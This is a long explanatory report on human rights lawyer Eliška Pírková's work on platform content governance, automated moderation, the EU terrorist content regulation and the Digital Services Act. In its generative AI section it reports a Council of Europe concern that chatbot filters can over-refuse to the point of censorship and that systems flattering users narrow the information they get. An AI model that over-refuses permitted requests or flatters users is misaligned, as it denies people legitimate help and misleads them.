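# Eliška Pírková on platform governance, the EU AI Act and human rights

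## Pírková's career and her framework for governing online content

Eliška Pírková is a human rights lawyer who worked in Brussels for Access Now, an international organisation that campaigns for human rights online. She became its senior policy analyst and global freedom of expression lead. Her main subject was content governance, which is how states, platforms or both together make and enforce rules about online content. Most of the work she signed concerns social media and other platforms. On the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, Access Now spoke mainly through her colleagues and through coalitions of organisations.

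### Career

The fullest account of her early career is *Eliska Pirkova*, a speaker page from the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. She earned a European master's degree in human rights and democratisation, worked on minority rights at institutions including the European Centre for Minority Issues in Kosovo, and did legal research in Helsinki. As a trainee at the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, she researched and co-drafted policy papers on online terrorist content, the effects of AI on fundamental rights, and public authorities' use of face recognition. She was also working on a doctoral dissertation about online expression and intermediary liability, the legal responsibility of platforms for what their users post.

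The earliest article on her Access Now staff profile, *Eliška Pírková*, is from September 2019 and covers three European cases involving Facebook. The latest item is from 6 May 2025, and the organisation now marks the profile as an archived biography.

Alongside that job she advised the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. She was one of six independent experts on the Council of Europe's *Committee of Experts on Combating Hate Speech* (2020), whose mandate ran to the end of 2021. In 2024 she was also an independent expert on the *Committee of Experts on the Impacts of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which prepared guidance on generative AI and freedom of expression. Three other members led the drafting, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting report* (2025).

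### The legal rules behind the framework

Pírková set out her approach in *26 recommendations on content governance*, a guide for lawmakers, regulators and companies that she wrote with her colleague Javier Pallero. Access Now published it in March 2020. Pírková and Pallero start from rules that already existed in human rights law and EU law.

A state may restrict speech only if the restriction meets the tests of legality, necessity and proportionality. A law must authorise the restriction and be clear enough for people to foresee what it forbids. The restriction must serve a legitimate aim, meet a real need and go no further than the aim requires. The European Court of Human Rights also considers who spoke, how much influence the speaker has, how the words spread and what effect they could have. Pírková and Pallero infer that overbroad legal definitions will lead to unnecessary restrictions.

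The conditional liability exemption protects companies that host other people's content. Under the EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000, a host is not liable for an illegal post that it does not know about. Once it has "actual knowledge" of the post, it must act quickly or face liability. The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 platform law, now contains this rule. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives platforms broader protection. It shields them from liability for most of what users post and for editing or removing lawful posts.

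Pírková and Pallero oppose full immunity because it leaves victims without a remedy. They also oppose strict liability, under which a host is liable for illegal posts whether or not it knew of them, because it gives hosts a strong incentive to remove too much. They favour a conditional exemption but found a flaw in the European version as it stood in 2020. It gave no explicit protection to platforms that searched for illegal content on their own initiative, even while governments were pressing them to do so.

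EU law also forbids states to impose a general monitoring obligation, a duty to check all users' content for illegality, though platforms may still choose to scan everything. In *L'Oréal*, a trademark case, the EU's Court of Justice left room for a narrower, time-limited duty to prevent the same user from infringing the same right again. Pírková and Pallero go further than EU law and want legislators to rule out that narrower duty too. They argue that a recognition tool can find the forbidden item only by examining every upload, so a specific duty turns into a general one.

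### State regulation, self-regulation and co-regulation

The guide divides content governance into three types according to who makes and enforces the rules.

State regulation covers any binding instrument that a local, national or regional public institution enacts. Pírková and Pallero worry that governments write vague or hurried laws and then leave companies to apply them. In 2019 Australia amended its criminal code in 48 hours to add prison sentences for executives whose platforms fail to remove "extremist content" in time. Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) requires platforms to assess posts under German criminal law and take down the illegal ones, a task that normally belongs to an independent adjudicator.

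Self-regulation is what a platform does under its own terms of service, which often forbid lawful as well as illegal material. It includes content moderation, which is deciding whether to host, restrict or remove a piece of user content, and content curation, which is deciding how far content spreads and how prominently users see it. The authors object that moderation rules are opaque and that users have little chance to contest a decision. On curation, they argue that platforms have a reason to amplify sensational material because they earn more from advertising when users stay longer, and that users seldom know why a post has reached them.

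Co-regulation is self-regulation that public authorities encourage, support and sometimes monitor. One example is the EU Code of Conduct on Countering Illegal Hate Speech, a set of voluntary commitments by companies. Officials often negotiate such agreements directly with companies, without a parliament's approval, and threaten legislation if a company disappoints them. Companies under that threat will tend to remove lawful posts along with illegal ones. The authors would accept co-regulation if it came with open procedures, evidence, democratic oversight and a way for users to obtain redress.

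To show that these failures affect real people, they cite cases from Access Now's Digital Security Helpline, which gives technical help to activists, journalists and other civil society groups. About 311 of its cases in 2019, roughly 20% of the year's total, involved content moderation. Some clients wanted wrongly removed material restored. Others wanted harassment, impersonation or death threats taken down, often after the platform had ignored or refused their requests.

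The figure shows that people at risk are harmed by both removals and inaction, and that the platforms' own channels fail some of them. It does not measure how often platforms get decisions wrong. The helpline's clients are a self-selected group, the count covers only YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and Pírková and Pallero do not say how the 311 cases split between the two complaints. They report an increase but give no figure for an earlier year.

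### What the guide recommends

Thirteen of the 26 recommendations address states, ten address platforms and three address co-regulation. Those for states contain most of the legal mechanisms, and their central question is when a host "knows" that a post is illegal. If any complaint counted as knowledge, a cautious company would delete whatever anyone complained about. Pírková and Pallero therefore propose that in most cases only an order from a court or an independent administrative body should count as knowledge.

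They allow one exception, for manifestly illegal content, which a platform can recognise as illegal without further legal or factual analysis. Their standard example is child sexual abuse material. Legislators would have to define each category by reference to specific legal provisions and keep the list short. The law could require a platform to restrict access to this material temporarily on the basis of a private complaint alone, and an independent adjudicator would then review the case without delay. A platform should not be liable for leaving up content outside the list if it has received no order to remove it.

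Under the notice and action procedure in EU law, someone reports content as illegal, and the platform must assess the report and respond. The authors propose different versions of the procedure for different types of content.

| Content | Procedure | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged copyright infringement | Notice-and-notice | The platform forwards the complaint to the user who posted the material, and its part ends there. The user removes the material or replies. |
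| Alleged defamation and other claims that depend on context | Notice-wait-and-takedown | The platform forwards the complaint and waits a week before it blocks or removes anything, so that the user can object. |
| Manifestly illegal content | Notice-and-takedown | The platform acts on a private complaint. |
| Any content | Notice-and-judicial-takedown | A court decides. Users and victims can both choose this route. |

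A valid complaint would have to state its reason, locate the content, provide supporting evidence, consider the defences open to the user who posted it, and declare good faith. The platform would notify the user before acting, unless a warning could endanger a criminal investigation. The user could file a counter-notice, and people who abuse the system would face proportionate sanctions. The framework rules out "stay-down" duties, which require platforms to prevent removed material from reappearing, because platforms can usually comply only by monitoring all uploads.

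The defamation procedure fits the scheme less well than the other procedures do. Defamation depends heavily on context, yet after a week the platform may take the post down without a court's involvement. The platform faces no penalty if it waits for a court order instead, which softens the conflict.

The last part of the framework is appeals, which are needed because Pírková and Pallero regard some errors as inevitable. They want every platform to offer an accessible and affordable appeal, both to the person whose post it removed and to the person whose complaint it refused. Courts must remain available in either case. A platform could remedy its own mistakes by restoring the post, offering a right of reply with the same reach as the original, apologising or paying compensation.

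The ten recommendations for platforms apply the same ideas to companies' own rules. Companies should explain their rules in advance, take local context into account, keep humans involved where automated tools cannot judge meaning, and use bans only as a last resort, after a serious infringement or repeated offences. The three recommendations on co-regulation call for a binding legal framework, a clear division of duties between states and companies, and protection against abuse.

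### The argument, and whether courts could cope

Much of the guide follows from the argument that a state fails in its duty to protect human rights if it leaves companies to decide which posts are illegal. Companies, by contrast, have a responsibility to respect those rights. Deciding that a post is illegal requires applying the law to the facts and weighing the restriction against its aim. Courts and independent authorities have the expertise, independence and appeal procedures to do this. A private company has commercial aims, and when it faces liability for leaving a post up, deleting it is the safer choice.

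The conclusion concerns only legality. Platforms could still remove lawful posts under their own terms, and a company that wanted to avoid the courts could write terms that prohibit more than the criminal law does. The ten recommendations for platforms cover those removals, but most depend on companies choosing to follow them.

A more practical objection is that no court system could handle the volume. Facebook alone had nearly 2.8 billion users in early 2021, and even a tiny rate of disputes would overwhelm judges who already take months over ordinary cases. Pírková and Pallero concede that swift responses are necessary and that governments struggle with resources, and they call on states to "strengthen and reformulate access to justice".

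They also divide responsibility for handling disputed content. Platforms would act on manifestly illegal content after a private complaint, copyright disputes would go first to the user, and an independent administrative body could take the place of a court. In urgent cases, the law could allow a temporary block while an adjudicator decides.

That would reduce the load, but by an unknown amount, because Access Now's *Guide* estimates neither the number of remaining cases nor the cost of deciding them. The organisation's web summary of the *Guide* puts manifestly illegal content at only "a small percentage" of the whole, which leaves a large remainder for adjudicators. Delay would also harm some of the helpline's own clients, including human rights defenders who want death threats or their private details removed at once. They would have to wait for an order unless legislators put such posts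 on the manifestly illegal list or allowed a temporary block. The argument against letting companies judge legality is strong in principle, but a working system would need fast, well-funded adjudicators, which most countries do not have.

### Two cases from 2021

On 7 January 2021, the day after the attack on the US Capitol, Facebook suspended President Donald Trump. It later referred the case to its Oversight Board, which it had created to review its moderation decisions. In a public comment to the Board, Access Now (2021) wrote that the removal "could be considered a necessary and proportionate response", since human rights law allows last-resort measures against incitement to violence. But it called it unacceptable for a private company to act as "a quasi-judicial body". It also complained of uneven enforcement, because Facebook had kept up the accounts of the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary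 group implicated in atrocities in Darfur, even though more than 20,000 Sudanese had asked for their removal. Pírková, quoted in Access Now's announcement, wanted attention to move from this one decision to the company's opaque decision-making.

On 5 May, the Oversight Board upheld the restriction but objected to the "indeterminate and standardless penalty of indefinite suspension" (*Former President Trump's suspension*). Under the three-part test, the suspension met the necessity requirement, but its open-ended length failed the legality requirement because Facebook had no clear rule for it.

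Access Now's reaction changed between two versions of its press release. In the first, copied by a New Zealand news site as Scoop's *Facebook Oversight Board* (2021), the organisation was "alarmed" by the Board's objection. In the version on its own site, Access Now's *Facebook Oversight Board* (2021), the organisation no longer says it is alarmed and welcomes the demand for clearer rules. Pírková's statement is the same in both. She supported keeping Trump off the platform but thought it "unclear" whether his record could justify an indefinite suspension. Her position was closer to the Board's than the first press release was. In June Facebook set the suspension at two years.

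Support for the suspension is consistent with the guide if the suspension is treated as a company enforcing its own terms, with a ban as the last resort. But Access Now also asserted that Trump's statements fell outside the right to freedom of expression, relying on experts rather than a court ruling. Pírková and Pallero had wanted to reserve that kind of legal judgement for independent adjudicators. Access Now responded that democratic institutions should take part in such decisions, but no procedure for this was available in January 2021.

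The other dispute concerned a general rule that Facebook was considering, which would treat "Zionist" as a protected category in its hate speech policy and remove attacks on Zionists where the word stood in for Jews or Israelis. Pírková opposed the idea with Marwa Fatafta, then Access Now's policy manager for the Middle East and North Africa, in *Why Facebook’s proposed hate speech policy on Zionism would only add fuel* (Fatafta and Pirkova, 2021). They argued that Zionism is a political ideology whose meaning people dispute, and that a rule equating Zionists with Jews would silence legitimate political speech by Palestinians and Jewish critics. They added that hate speech has no universally accepted definition and that Facebook relied on automated tools that could not read context. They also cited Palestinian complaints of past over-removal. These included page owners' reports of a 50–80%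 drop in reach around certain political events, though nobody had measured the effect independently.

Facebook replied that it already drew the distinction Fatafta and Pírková wanted. Its spokesperson Claire Lerner told The Intercept (2021) that the company allowed critical discussion of Zionists and removed attacks only "when context suggests the word is being used as a proxy". This answers their objection of principle, since they did not defend attacks on Jews under another name, but it leaves their practical objection unresolved because the policy depends on whether moderators and software can detect the proxy use.

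Meta, Facebook's parent company, reopened the question in 2024, and Access Now objected again, arguing that speech against an ideology deserves protection even when it offends, while incitement against people does not. That July, Meta widened its rule. It now removes posts that target "Zionists" with dehumanising comparisons, calls for harm or denials of existence, because in such posts the word "often appears to be a proxy", according to Meta's *Update from the Policy Forum on our approach to ‘Zionist’*. In the same announcement, Meta conceded that there is "nothing approaching a global consensus" on what the term means. The final rule covers less speech than Fatafta and Pírková had feared in 2021, when Facebook's definition of an attack extended to expressions of contempt and cursing. But moderators no longer have to establish what the word meant in each post, even though Meta says only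 that it "often" appears to be a proxy.

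## Automated moderation and one-hour removal orders

Large platforms use software to find posts that break the law or the platform's own rules. Some of these tools are upload filters, which check content as a user posts it and can block it before anyone sees it. Pírková and Pallero trace the first upload filters to early concern about copyright and pornography, and object that companies now use tools developed for copyright enforcement to regulate speech in general.

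### Matching and prediction

Matching compares a file with a database of files that someone has already judged. The software turns each image or video into a short signature, called a hash, and searches the database for the same or a very similar one. Prediction deals with content that nobody has judged yet. Developers train a machine-learning model on labelled examples, and the model estimates whether a new post belongs to the same category.

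Prediction can get the content itself wrong. Hash matching usually identifies the file correctly, but a hash contains no information about why someone posted it, so a news report that reuses a terrorist group's video can match just as the original does.

*Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), provides the best recent evidence on how platforms use both methods. FRA interviewed 62 officials, company staff and outside experts. Interviewees said that platforms remove matched terrorist content automatically, while a person usually reviews what a model has flagged. But one described high-risk events, such as protests, when a platform removed everything its tools flagged as suspicious and postponed human review, sometimes for up to 24 hours.

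### The argument of 2020

In February 2020, Pírková and Eva Simon, of the civil liberties organisation Liberties, made the case against trusting these tools in an article for Access Now. They accepted that platforms need automation to handle the volume of posts. Their argument has four premises:

1. Whether a post is legitimate often depends on its context, including what the author meant and how it affects other people.
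2. Software finds patterns like those in its training data and does not understand meaning or intention.
3. No training data for a category such as "hate speech" is free of ambiguity, which limits how well software can learn the category.
4. Governments demand quick removal and threaten fines, so companies rely on the software anyway.

They conclude that platforms will remove lawful posts by journalists, activists, comedians and ordinary users. In 2017, YouTube's upload filter shut down Ariana Grande's stream of her benefit concert, One Love Manchester, for violating her copyright. Automated tools also removed thousands of YouTube videos from Syria that could have served as evidence of atrocities against civilians.

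The concert illustrates missing context more than poor recognition, because the filter may have identified the songs correctly but lacked the information needed to determine that the singer was entitled to perform them. The Syrian videos raise a similar problem, since the same footage can be propaganda on one channel and evidence on another. These cases show that errors can be serious, but not how common they are.

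The guide that Pírková and Pallero published the following month advises lawmakers to use automated measures "only in limited cases" and companies to foster human decision-making. It also opposes any duty for hosts to examine every upload, so it would allow few legally required filters. Pírková later co-wrote *Spotlight on Artificial Intelligence and Freedom of Expression*, a 2021 policy manual from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), an intergovernmental security body.

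### Why an accurate filter can still be mostly wrong

When illegal posts are rare, even a very accurate filter can flag more lawful posts than illegal ones. On a hypothetical platform with 1,000,000 posts, of which 1,000 are illegal, a filter that is right 99% of the time on both kinds would catch 990 illegal posts. It would also flag 1% of the 999,000 lawful posts, or 9,990. Only about 9% of its 10,980 flags would be correct.

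If *p* is the share of posts that are illegal and *a* is the filter's accuracy on both legal and illegal posts, the share of flags that are correct is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)). The table shows how this share changes with *p* and *a*.

| Illegal posts per million | Accuracy | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
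| 1,000 | 99.9% | 999 | 999 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 99,000 | 9,000 | 92% |

Even if the filter's error rate fell to a tenth of its current level, half of the posts it flagged would still be legal. The 99% accurate filter's flags are correct far more often in a queue where one post in ten is illegal, such as posts that users have already reported. A filter's usefulness therefore depends on both its accuracy and where a platform uses it.

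Human review can correct the false alarms if reviewers have time. Interviewees told FRA that outsourced moderators get 10 to 20 seconds per decision, which may be enough for simple cases but not for posts that depend on local context or use an unfamiliar dialect. At that pace, reviewing the 10,980 flags in the example would take 30 to 61 hours of work.

### What language models have changed

Pírková and Simon also wrote that the term "artificial intelligence" suggests a superhuman intellect, but that "nothing of the sort exists, nor is it on the horizon". Their forecast was wrong. Large language models can now explain a joke, translate slang and apply a written policy to a post that was not in their training data. A moderator needs only a system whose decisions agree with those of careful people, though philosophers may still dispute whether this is understanding. The second premise no longer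 holds as a general claim about what software can do.

In interviews held between July 2024 and January 2025, people told FRA that platforms' detection models had improved considerably but were overestimated. Text and speech carried the highest risk of false alarms, because the classifiers ignored context and confused calls to violence with sarcasm or historical references. A classifier that looked for the name of a terrorist organisation could flag reporting on the Taliban's takeover of Afghanistan. These faults come from ignoring context, so they are weak evidence about language models that can use it.

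Automated moderation still works less well in smaller languages. FRA's interviewees reported difficulties with African and Asian languages, dialects and non-Latin scripts. A review that Meta commissioned of its conduct during the May 2021 crisis in Israel and Palestine found that its classifiers appeared to make more errors in Palestinian Arabic, and that the company under-enforced its rules in Hebrew. Meta had also put the hashtag #AlAqsa on a block list because it resembled the name of a listed terrorist group, and this hid posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque from search results. English is still overrepresented in the training data of newer models, according to the Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), although developers are making improvements. A model that performs well in English may therefore perform poorly in Amharic or Palestinian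 Arabic.

The 2020 article also doesn't compare software with human moderators, a comparison that now matters more. These moderators are often outsourced workers with an hourly quota, a limit on how many cases they can escalate and, in some companies, guidance only in English. One of FRA's interviewees said false alarms from models were only "slightly higher" than those from people. If a language model makes fewer mistakes than a hurried moderator, more automation would protect lawful speech better.

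Greater accuracy does not settle the other parts of the argument. The third premise still holds because people disagree about what the law forbids, and where competent officials disagree, a model can only reproduce somebody's choice. Officials told FRA that experts from different countries may judge the same content differently, and that "glorification" of terrorism is especially hard to separate from lawful opinion.

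Greater accuracy would also leave problems of due process and remedy unsolved. Even if its software made no mistakes, a company would lack a court's authority to rule on whether posts are legal. Better software would make wrongful removals rarer, but it would not improve the appeals process for users whose posts were still wrongly removed. On some platforms, according to FRA's interviewees, the tool that removed a post also decides the user's complaint, or the complaint lapses if nobody handles it within a period such as 48 hours.

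### How the terrorist content regulation works

Regulation (EU) 2021/784 on terrorist content online made the fourth premise, legal pressure for speed, much more concrete. The Commission proposed it in 2018, and it has applied since 2022. Albus notes in *Eyes Shut, Fingers Crossed* that it was the first EU instrument to set binding rules for hosts on moderating illegal content. It bases its definition of terrorist content on the offences in the EU's 2017 counterterrorism directive and exempts material published for education, journalism, art, research or counterterrorism.

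The process starts with a removal order, a binding instruction from a public authority to take down or block specified content. Each member state chooses its own authority, and most have chosen police, intelligence services, prosecutors or regulators. FRA found that courts take part in only a few countries. The order must explain why the content counts as terrorist content. Except in urgent cases, an authority that has never sent a host an order must first give it at least 12 hours' notice of the procedure.

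Once the order arrives, the host has one hour to remove the content or block it throughout the EU. The hour excludes any time when technical problems, obvious errors or missing information prevent compliance. A host that thinks the content is lawful must still comply before objecting, or risk a fine.

Many orders go to a host whose main establishment or legal representative is in another country. The issuing authority then sends a copy to its counterpart in that country, which may review the order on its own initiative and must do so if the host or the user asks. The counterpart has 72 hours to decide. If it finds a serious or manifest breach of the regulation or of fundamental rights, the order loses its effect.

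An authority can also declare a host "exposed" to terrorist content, for example after two final removal orders in 12 months. The host must then take "specific measures" against such content. It chooses the measures, which may include automated tools with human oversight and must be targeted and proportionate. It must also offer users a complaint procedure.

Hosts and users can challenge an order in the courts of the country that issued it, but only after the content has been removed. A user abroad may have to sue in a foreign language under an unfamiliar legal system. The user may not know of the order, because authorities can tell the host to keep it secret temporarily on public security grounds.

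### Objections to the law and the case for speed

In 2020, Pírková, Simon and Pallero objected to fines for slow removal and to rulings on legality without an independent adjudicator. Both objections apply directly to this scheme. Three UN special rapporteurs had already warned in 2018 that the Commission's draft could cover content that was not criminal.

The final text addressed some of this criticism. Legislators tied the definition more closely to criminal law. The draft would have required every host that received a removal order to take proactive measures, whereas the adopted law limits that duty to hosts that an authority has declared exposed. It also states that specific measures do not include a general monitoring obligation. But some of FRA's interviewees doubt that a host could achieve the expected results without scanning everything, which is close to Pírková and Pallero's argument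 about specific duties. The law kept the one-hour deadline and does not require the issuing authority to be independent of the government.

Governments justify the deadline by pointing to how fast terrorist material spreads. The 2019 Christchurch attack was streamed live and has since inspired other attackers. FRA's interviewees in every professional group, including civil society, accepted that platforms must take down such footage quickly.

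The case is weaker for older propaganda that few people are watching. Some officials told FRA they found a delay of up to 24 hours acceptable, and some experts said authorities collect items and send them in batches. In the Netherlands, WODC's *Evaluation of Implementation Act on the Regulation on Terrorist Content Online* (2026), an official study, found that legal assessment, paperwork and checks with the police are time-consuming. Content can stay online in the meantime. The law sets no deadline for the authority's work but gives the host only an hour, which is too little for much review of its own.

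### The French challenge

In August 2023, Access Now and five other organisations tried to have the regulation struck down by challenging the French decree that implemented it before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. They filed their full arguments that November in the *Mémoire complémentaire* (2023) of La Quadrature du Net, the French digital rights group that led the case. They argued that the regulation violated freedom of expression, privacy and the right to an effective remedy. Only the EU's Court of Justice can declare an EU law invalid, so they also asked the French court to refer the question there.

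The court rejected the claim on 16 June 2025 and refused to refer it (Conseil d'État's *N° 478441* (2025)). It held that the immediate risk from terrorist content justified the one-hour limit and that the definition was precise enough. It acknowledged that nobody could get a judge to suspend an order within the hour, but did not find this disproportionate in itself, because a remedy was available afterwards. On Pírková and Pallero's central demand, it held that neither the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights nor the European Convention on Human Rights requires the issuing authority to be institutionally independent of the government.

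French law gives a person 48 hours to challenge a removal order, and a single judge should rule within 72 hours. This is close to the quick adjudication that Pírková and Pallero's scheme would need, but it comes after the removal, and a user who learns of the order late may miss the deadline.

That part of the ruling is open to question. FRA notes that, according to the European Court of Human Rights, judicial review that happens only afterwards and only on request might not protect sufficiently against abuse. France's Constitutional Council had also struck down a national one-hour rule for terrorist content in June 2020. The coalition was disappointed, and the title of EDRi's *French Administrative Supreme Court illegitimately buries the debate over internet censorship law* (2025) sums up its complaint. A court in another member state could still refer the question to the Court of Justice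 of the EU.

### How authorities have used the regulation

Removal orders are fairly rare. The European Commission (2024) knew of at least 349 by the end of 2023, from six member states. Germany's federal police issued 482 in 2024 and 245 in 2025, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Publication of Transparency Report 2025 on addressing terrorist content online* (2026). Hosts failed to carry out only 0.8% of the 2025 orders, and 203 of the 245 went to hosts outside Germany, according to heise online's *Federal Criminal Police Office* (2026). The Dutch authority issued about 330 in 2024 and 2025, which WODC puts at around 20% of the EU total, implying roughly 1,650 orders across the EU.

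Authorities send far more referrals, which ask a host to check content against its own terms, than removal orders. In 2023, member states sent 35,164 referrals through Europol's platform and only 329 removal orders, according to FRA. The German regulator attributes the fall in orders to hosts removing more content after referrals. The regulation's safeguards, including reasons, cross-border review and the right to challenge an order in court, do not cover referrals. Officials and outside experts told FRA that hosts have become more responsive because they know an order and a penalty may follow. This supports the 2020 guide's warning about voluntary cooperation under threat.

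There is less evidence that the orders themselves suppress lawful speech. WODC found no sign of systematic over-removal. The Dutch authority drops about three-quarters of the content it flags, because the content falls into a grey area or is already gone. But WODC relied mainly on documents, interviews and workshops, and it cautions that no court has reviewed the authority's decisions because nobody has appealed. FRA found no court challenge to an order anywhere in the EU by the end of 2024, and its interviewees knew of no order that a second authority had overturned. The available figures fit two explanations for the lack of challenges. Officials say the content is too plainly terrorist for anyone to defend, while civil society experts point to users who do not know their rights or cannot sue abroad.

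Enforcement is also uneven. About 84% of the orders sent through Europol's platform up to March 2025 concerned jihadist content and 13% concerned right-wing content. Jihadist attacks were the deadliest in the EU in 2024, which explains part of the difference. Many officials also said that right-wing material is harder to classify.

The duty to take specific measures may affect more posts than removal orders do. Irish regulators declared TikTok, X, Instagram and Facebook exposed to terrorist content in late 2024, after each had received between 23 and 191 orders. Germany had already declared SoundCloud exposed after two. The Bundesnetzagentur reports that in 2025 German hosts removed 10,562 items under such measures, received 42 complaints and restored content in seven cases. Too few users complained for these figures to show how many of the other removals were wrong.

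### Generative AI

Pírková's later work also covered systems that produce content. She published *Generative AI and election disinformation: much ado about nothing?* in July 2024, during a year with many elections. According to the summary on her Access Now profile, she asked whether the technology was the disaster for democracy that many people predicted or "a lot of fuss over nothing".

The Council of Europe's guidance note of December 2025 covers generative AI and free expression more broadly. One of the Council's steering committees adopted the note, which draws on the work of many contributors, including the expert committee on which Pírková served, so its text is not evidence of her personal views.

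The Council of Europe note treats the filters inside generative AI tools as a possible form of content moderation. A chatbot that refuses a request for weapons instructions applies a content policy, much as a platform does when it removes a post. Badly designed or disproportionate filters can lead to undue influence or, at worst, censorship. The note also warns that systems that flatter users and repeat their beliefs can narrow the range of information people receive.

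The remedies in Pírková and Pallero's guide do not transfer easily to these tools. The guide's procedures begin with a published post that a platform can restore on appeal. When a chatbot refuses to write something or leaves a fact out of an answer, there is no post to restore, and the user may not notice the omission. The note identifies a considerable gap in monitoring undue restrictions on expression and calls for stronger oversight and disclosure, particularly for the finished products that people use.

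## The Digital Services Act: platform duties and political enforcement

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. The Commission proposed it in December 2020, Parliament approved the final text in July 2022, and it has applied in full since February 2024. The DSA mostly regulates how platforms decide about content and how the largest of them manage the harm their systems can cause, whereas under the terrorist content regulation an authority orders a host to remove a particular item. Other EU and national laws determine which content is illegal.

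Pírková supported this design. When negotiators reached a deal in April 2022, she praised its "human rights-centric framework" for placing responsibility on the companies that profit from platforms, though she thought the text "could be more ambitious" (Access Now's *The EU must hold VLOPs accountable*).

### Procedures for users

Under the DSA's notice and action procedure, a report must say where the post is and why it is illegal, and the host must decide in a timely and non-arbitrary way. If a diligent host could recognise the illegality without detailed legal examination, the report counts as knowledge of it, and the host can lose its exemption from liability if it doesn't act. Pírková and Pallero had wanted that knowledge to come, in most cases, only from a court or an independent administrative body. Platforms therefore still risk liability when they judge whether a post is legal, though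 only in the clearer cases.

A host that removes or demotes a post must give the user its reasons, including the legal or contractual ground and any use of automated tools. Platforms also send these statements of reasons to a public database that the Commission manages.

Users can then complain to the platform free of charge, and so can people whose reports it rejected. Qualified staff must supervise the decision, so the platform cannot leave it entirely to software. Both groups can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, which normally has 90 days to decide, or 180 in very complex cases. This costs the user little or nothing, and the platform pays the fees if the user wins. But under the text published by the Council of the EU (2022), these bodies' decisions do not bind platforms, which need only report how often they follow them. Both groups can still go to court at any stage.

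The law also requires platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations. Very large platforms must offer an option that does not rely on profiling the user.

### The yearly risk cycle

Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU have further duties once the Commission designates them as very large. Each year they go through three steps:

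1. **Assessment (Article 34).** The company identifies systemic risks that arise from its service's design, functioning or use. They include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, health and children. The company must examine its recommender, moderation and advertising systems, and must also make an assessment before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks.
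2. **Mitigation (Article 35).** It adopts reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, such as changing its recommendations or hiring more moderators, and considers how each measure affects fundamental rights.
3. **Audit (Article 37).** An independent auditor checks compliance at least once a year (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024).

If a marketplace's recommendations promote dangerous toys, for example, the Commission can ask whether the company tested for this and what it changed, without having to rule on every listing. But companies write the first account of their own risks, and categories such as "negative effects on civic discourse" are vague enough to cover much lawful speech. Access Now and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law proposed ways to assess risks to fundamental rights in a 2023 paper.

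### What Access Now asked for

Access Now published its first position papers in 2020. By April 2021 it considered member states "the biggest obstacle" because they were adopting national solutions. That September it wrote to members of the European Parliament with the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, and the European network EDRi. Pírková warned that a wrong turn could "steamroll freedom of expression" and devastate historically oppressed communities (Access Now's *Civil Society To EU*).

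Access Now wanted to keep the EU's ban on general monitoring obligations. Copyright holders were still seeking broad monitoring duties for search engines on the eve of the last negotiating round, according to Digitale Gesellschaft's *Ausnahmezustand im Digital Services Act* (2022). Negotiators rejected a late proposal to make search engines delist illegal content and websites, and Article 8 preserves the ban. The negotiators also left out two safeguards that Access Now wanted, one for encrypted communication and one against laws that require automated decisions.

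Some members of Parliament wanted fixed deadlines for removing content. Access Now argued that short deadlines cause platforms to remove lawful posts and rely on automated detection. Parliament's lead committee did not adopt such deadlines in December 2021, and Access Now's *Victories In The DSA Vote* listed this as a gain. The final law requires only "timely" decisions, but platforms still face some pressure to act quickly because Article 35 lists quick removal of illegal hate speech as a possible mitigation measure.

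Access Now campaigned against advertising based on surveillance of users, while large platforms and advertising companies lobbied against a full ban. The law prohibits platforms from targeting advertisements by profiling users with sensitive data, such as sexual orientation or political opinions, or by profiling anyone they are reasonably certain is a minor. Access Now's July 2022 guide, *The Digital Services Act*, called the result "only a partial victory" because other intrusive targeting remains legal.

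In December 2021, Access Now wrote that enforcement would "make or break" the Digital Services Act (DSA) and pointed to lessons from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Under the GDPR, the regulator in a company's EU home country leads most cross-border cases. Ireland therefore handles many of the largest companies, and cases have often taken years. Ireland defended the home-country model in the DSA negotiations. The final law leaves most platforms to national regulators, but the Commission supervises the very large platforms' risk duties and can fine them up to 6% of global turnover (Council of the EU's *Digital Services Act*). This avoided the Irish bottleneck but gave a powerful role to an institution led by politicians.

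### The crisis response mechanism

In March 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Commission proposed an emergency power over very large platforms. The EU had just banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, and the Commission wanted to be able to make platforms act quickly. Under its draft, it could decide alone that a crisis existed and then demand measures from the platforms.

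The proposal came during the trilogue, the closed-door negotiations between Parliament, national governments and the Commission. EDRi's *Public Statement on New Crisis Response Mechanism* (2022) objected that neither Parliament nor the governments had included such a power in their agreed positions. More than 700 members of Parliament would have to accept it or reject the whole law. Access Now was among the statement's first 16 signatories, and EDRi's *A new crisis response mechanism for the DSA* later counted 38 organisations.

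The best argument for an emergency power is that a yearly risk assessment is too slow in a war. The coalition replied that platforms can usually spot an emerging crisis early and respond under their own terms. It also cited European human rights case law, which allows emergency powers only when ordinary measures are "plainly inadequate". In Access Now's *Civil society to EU*, Pírková still welcomed the effort to make influential platforms act in emergencies, but she wanted checks against abuse because human rights violations peak when governments declare emergencies.

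The final text of Article 36, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, meets some of the demands.

| What the coalition asked for | What Article 36 provides |
|---|---|
| Parliament and courts scrutinise the declaration of a crisis | The Commission needs a recommendation from the European Board for Digital Services, which represents national regulators. It reports to Parliament but needs no approval from Parliament or a court. |
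| A crisis means a threat that could seriously destabilise the EU's basic structures | A crisis means extraordinary circumstances that lead to "a serious threat to public security or public health" in the EU or a significant part of it. |
| A short time limit that Parliament can review | The limit is three months. The Commission can extend it by up to three more if the Board recommends this. |
| An independent court repeatedly checks necessity and proportionality | The Commission makes this assessment. |
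| Transparent talks with platforms | The Commission must publish its decision, but Article 36 does not require it to publish the talks. |

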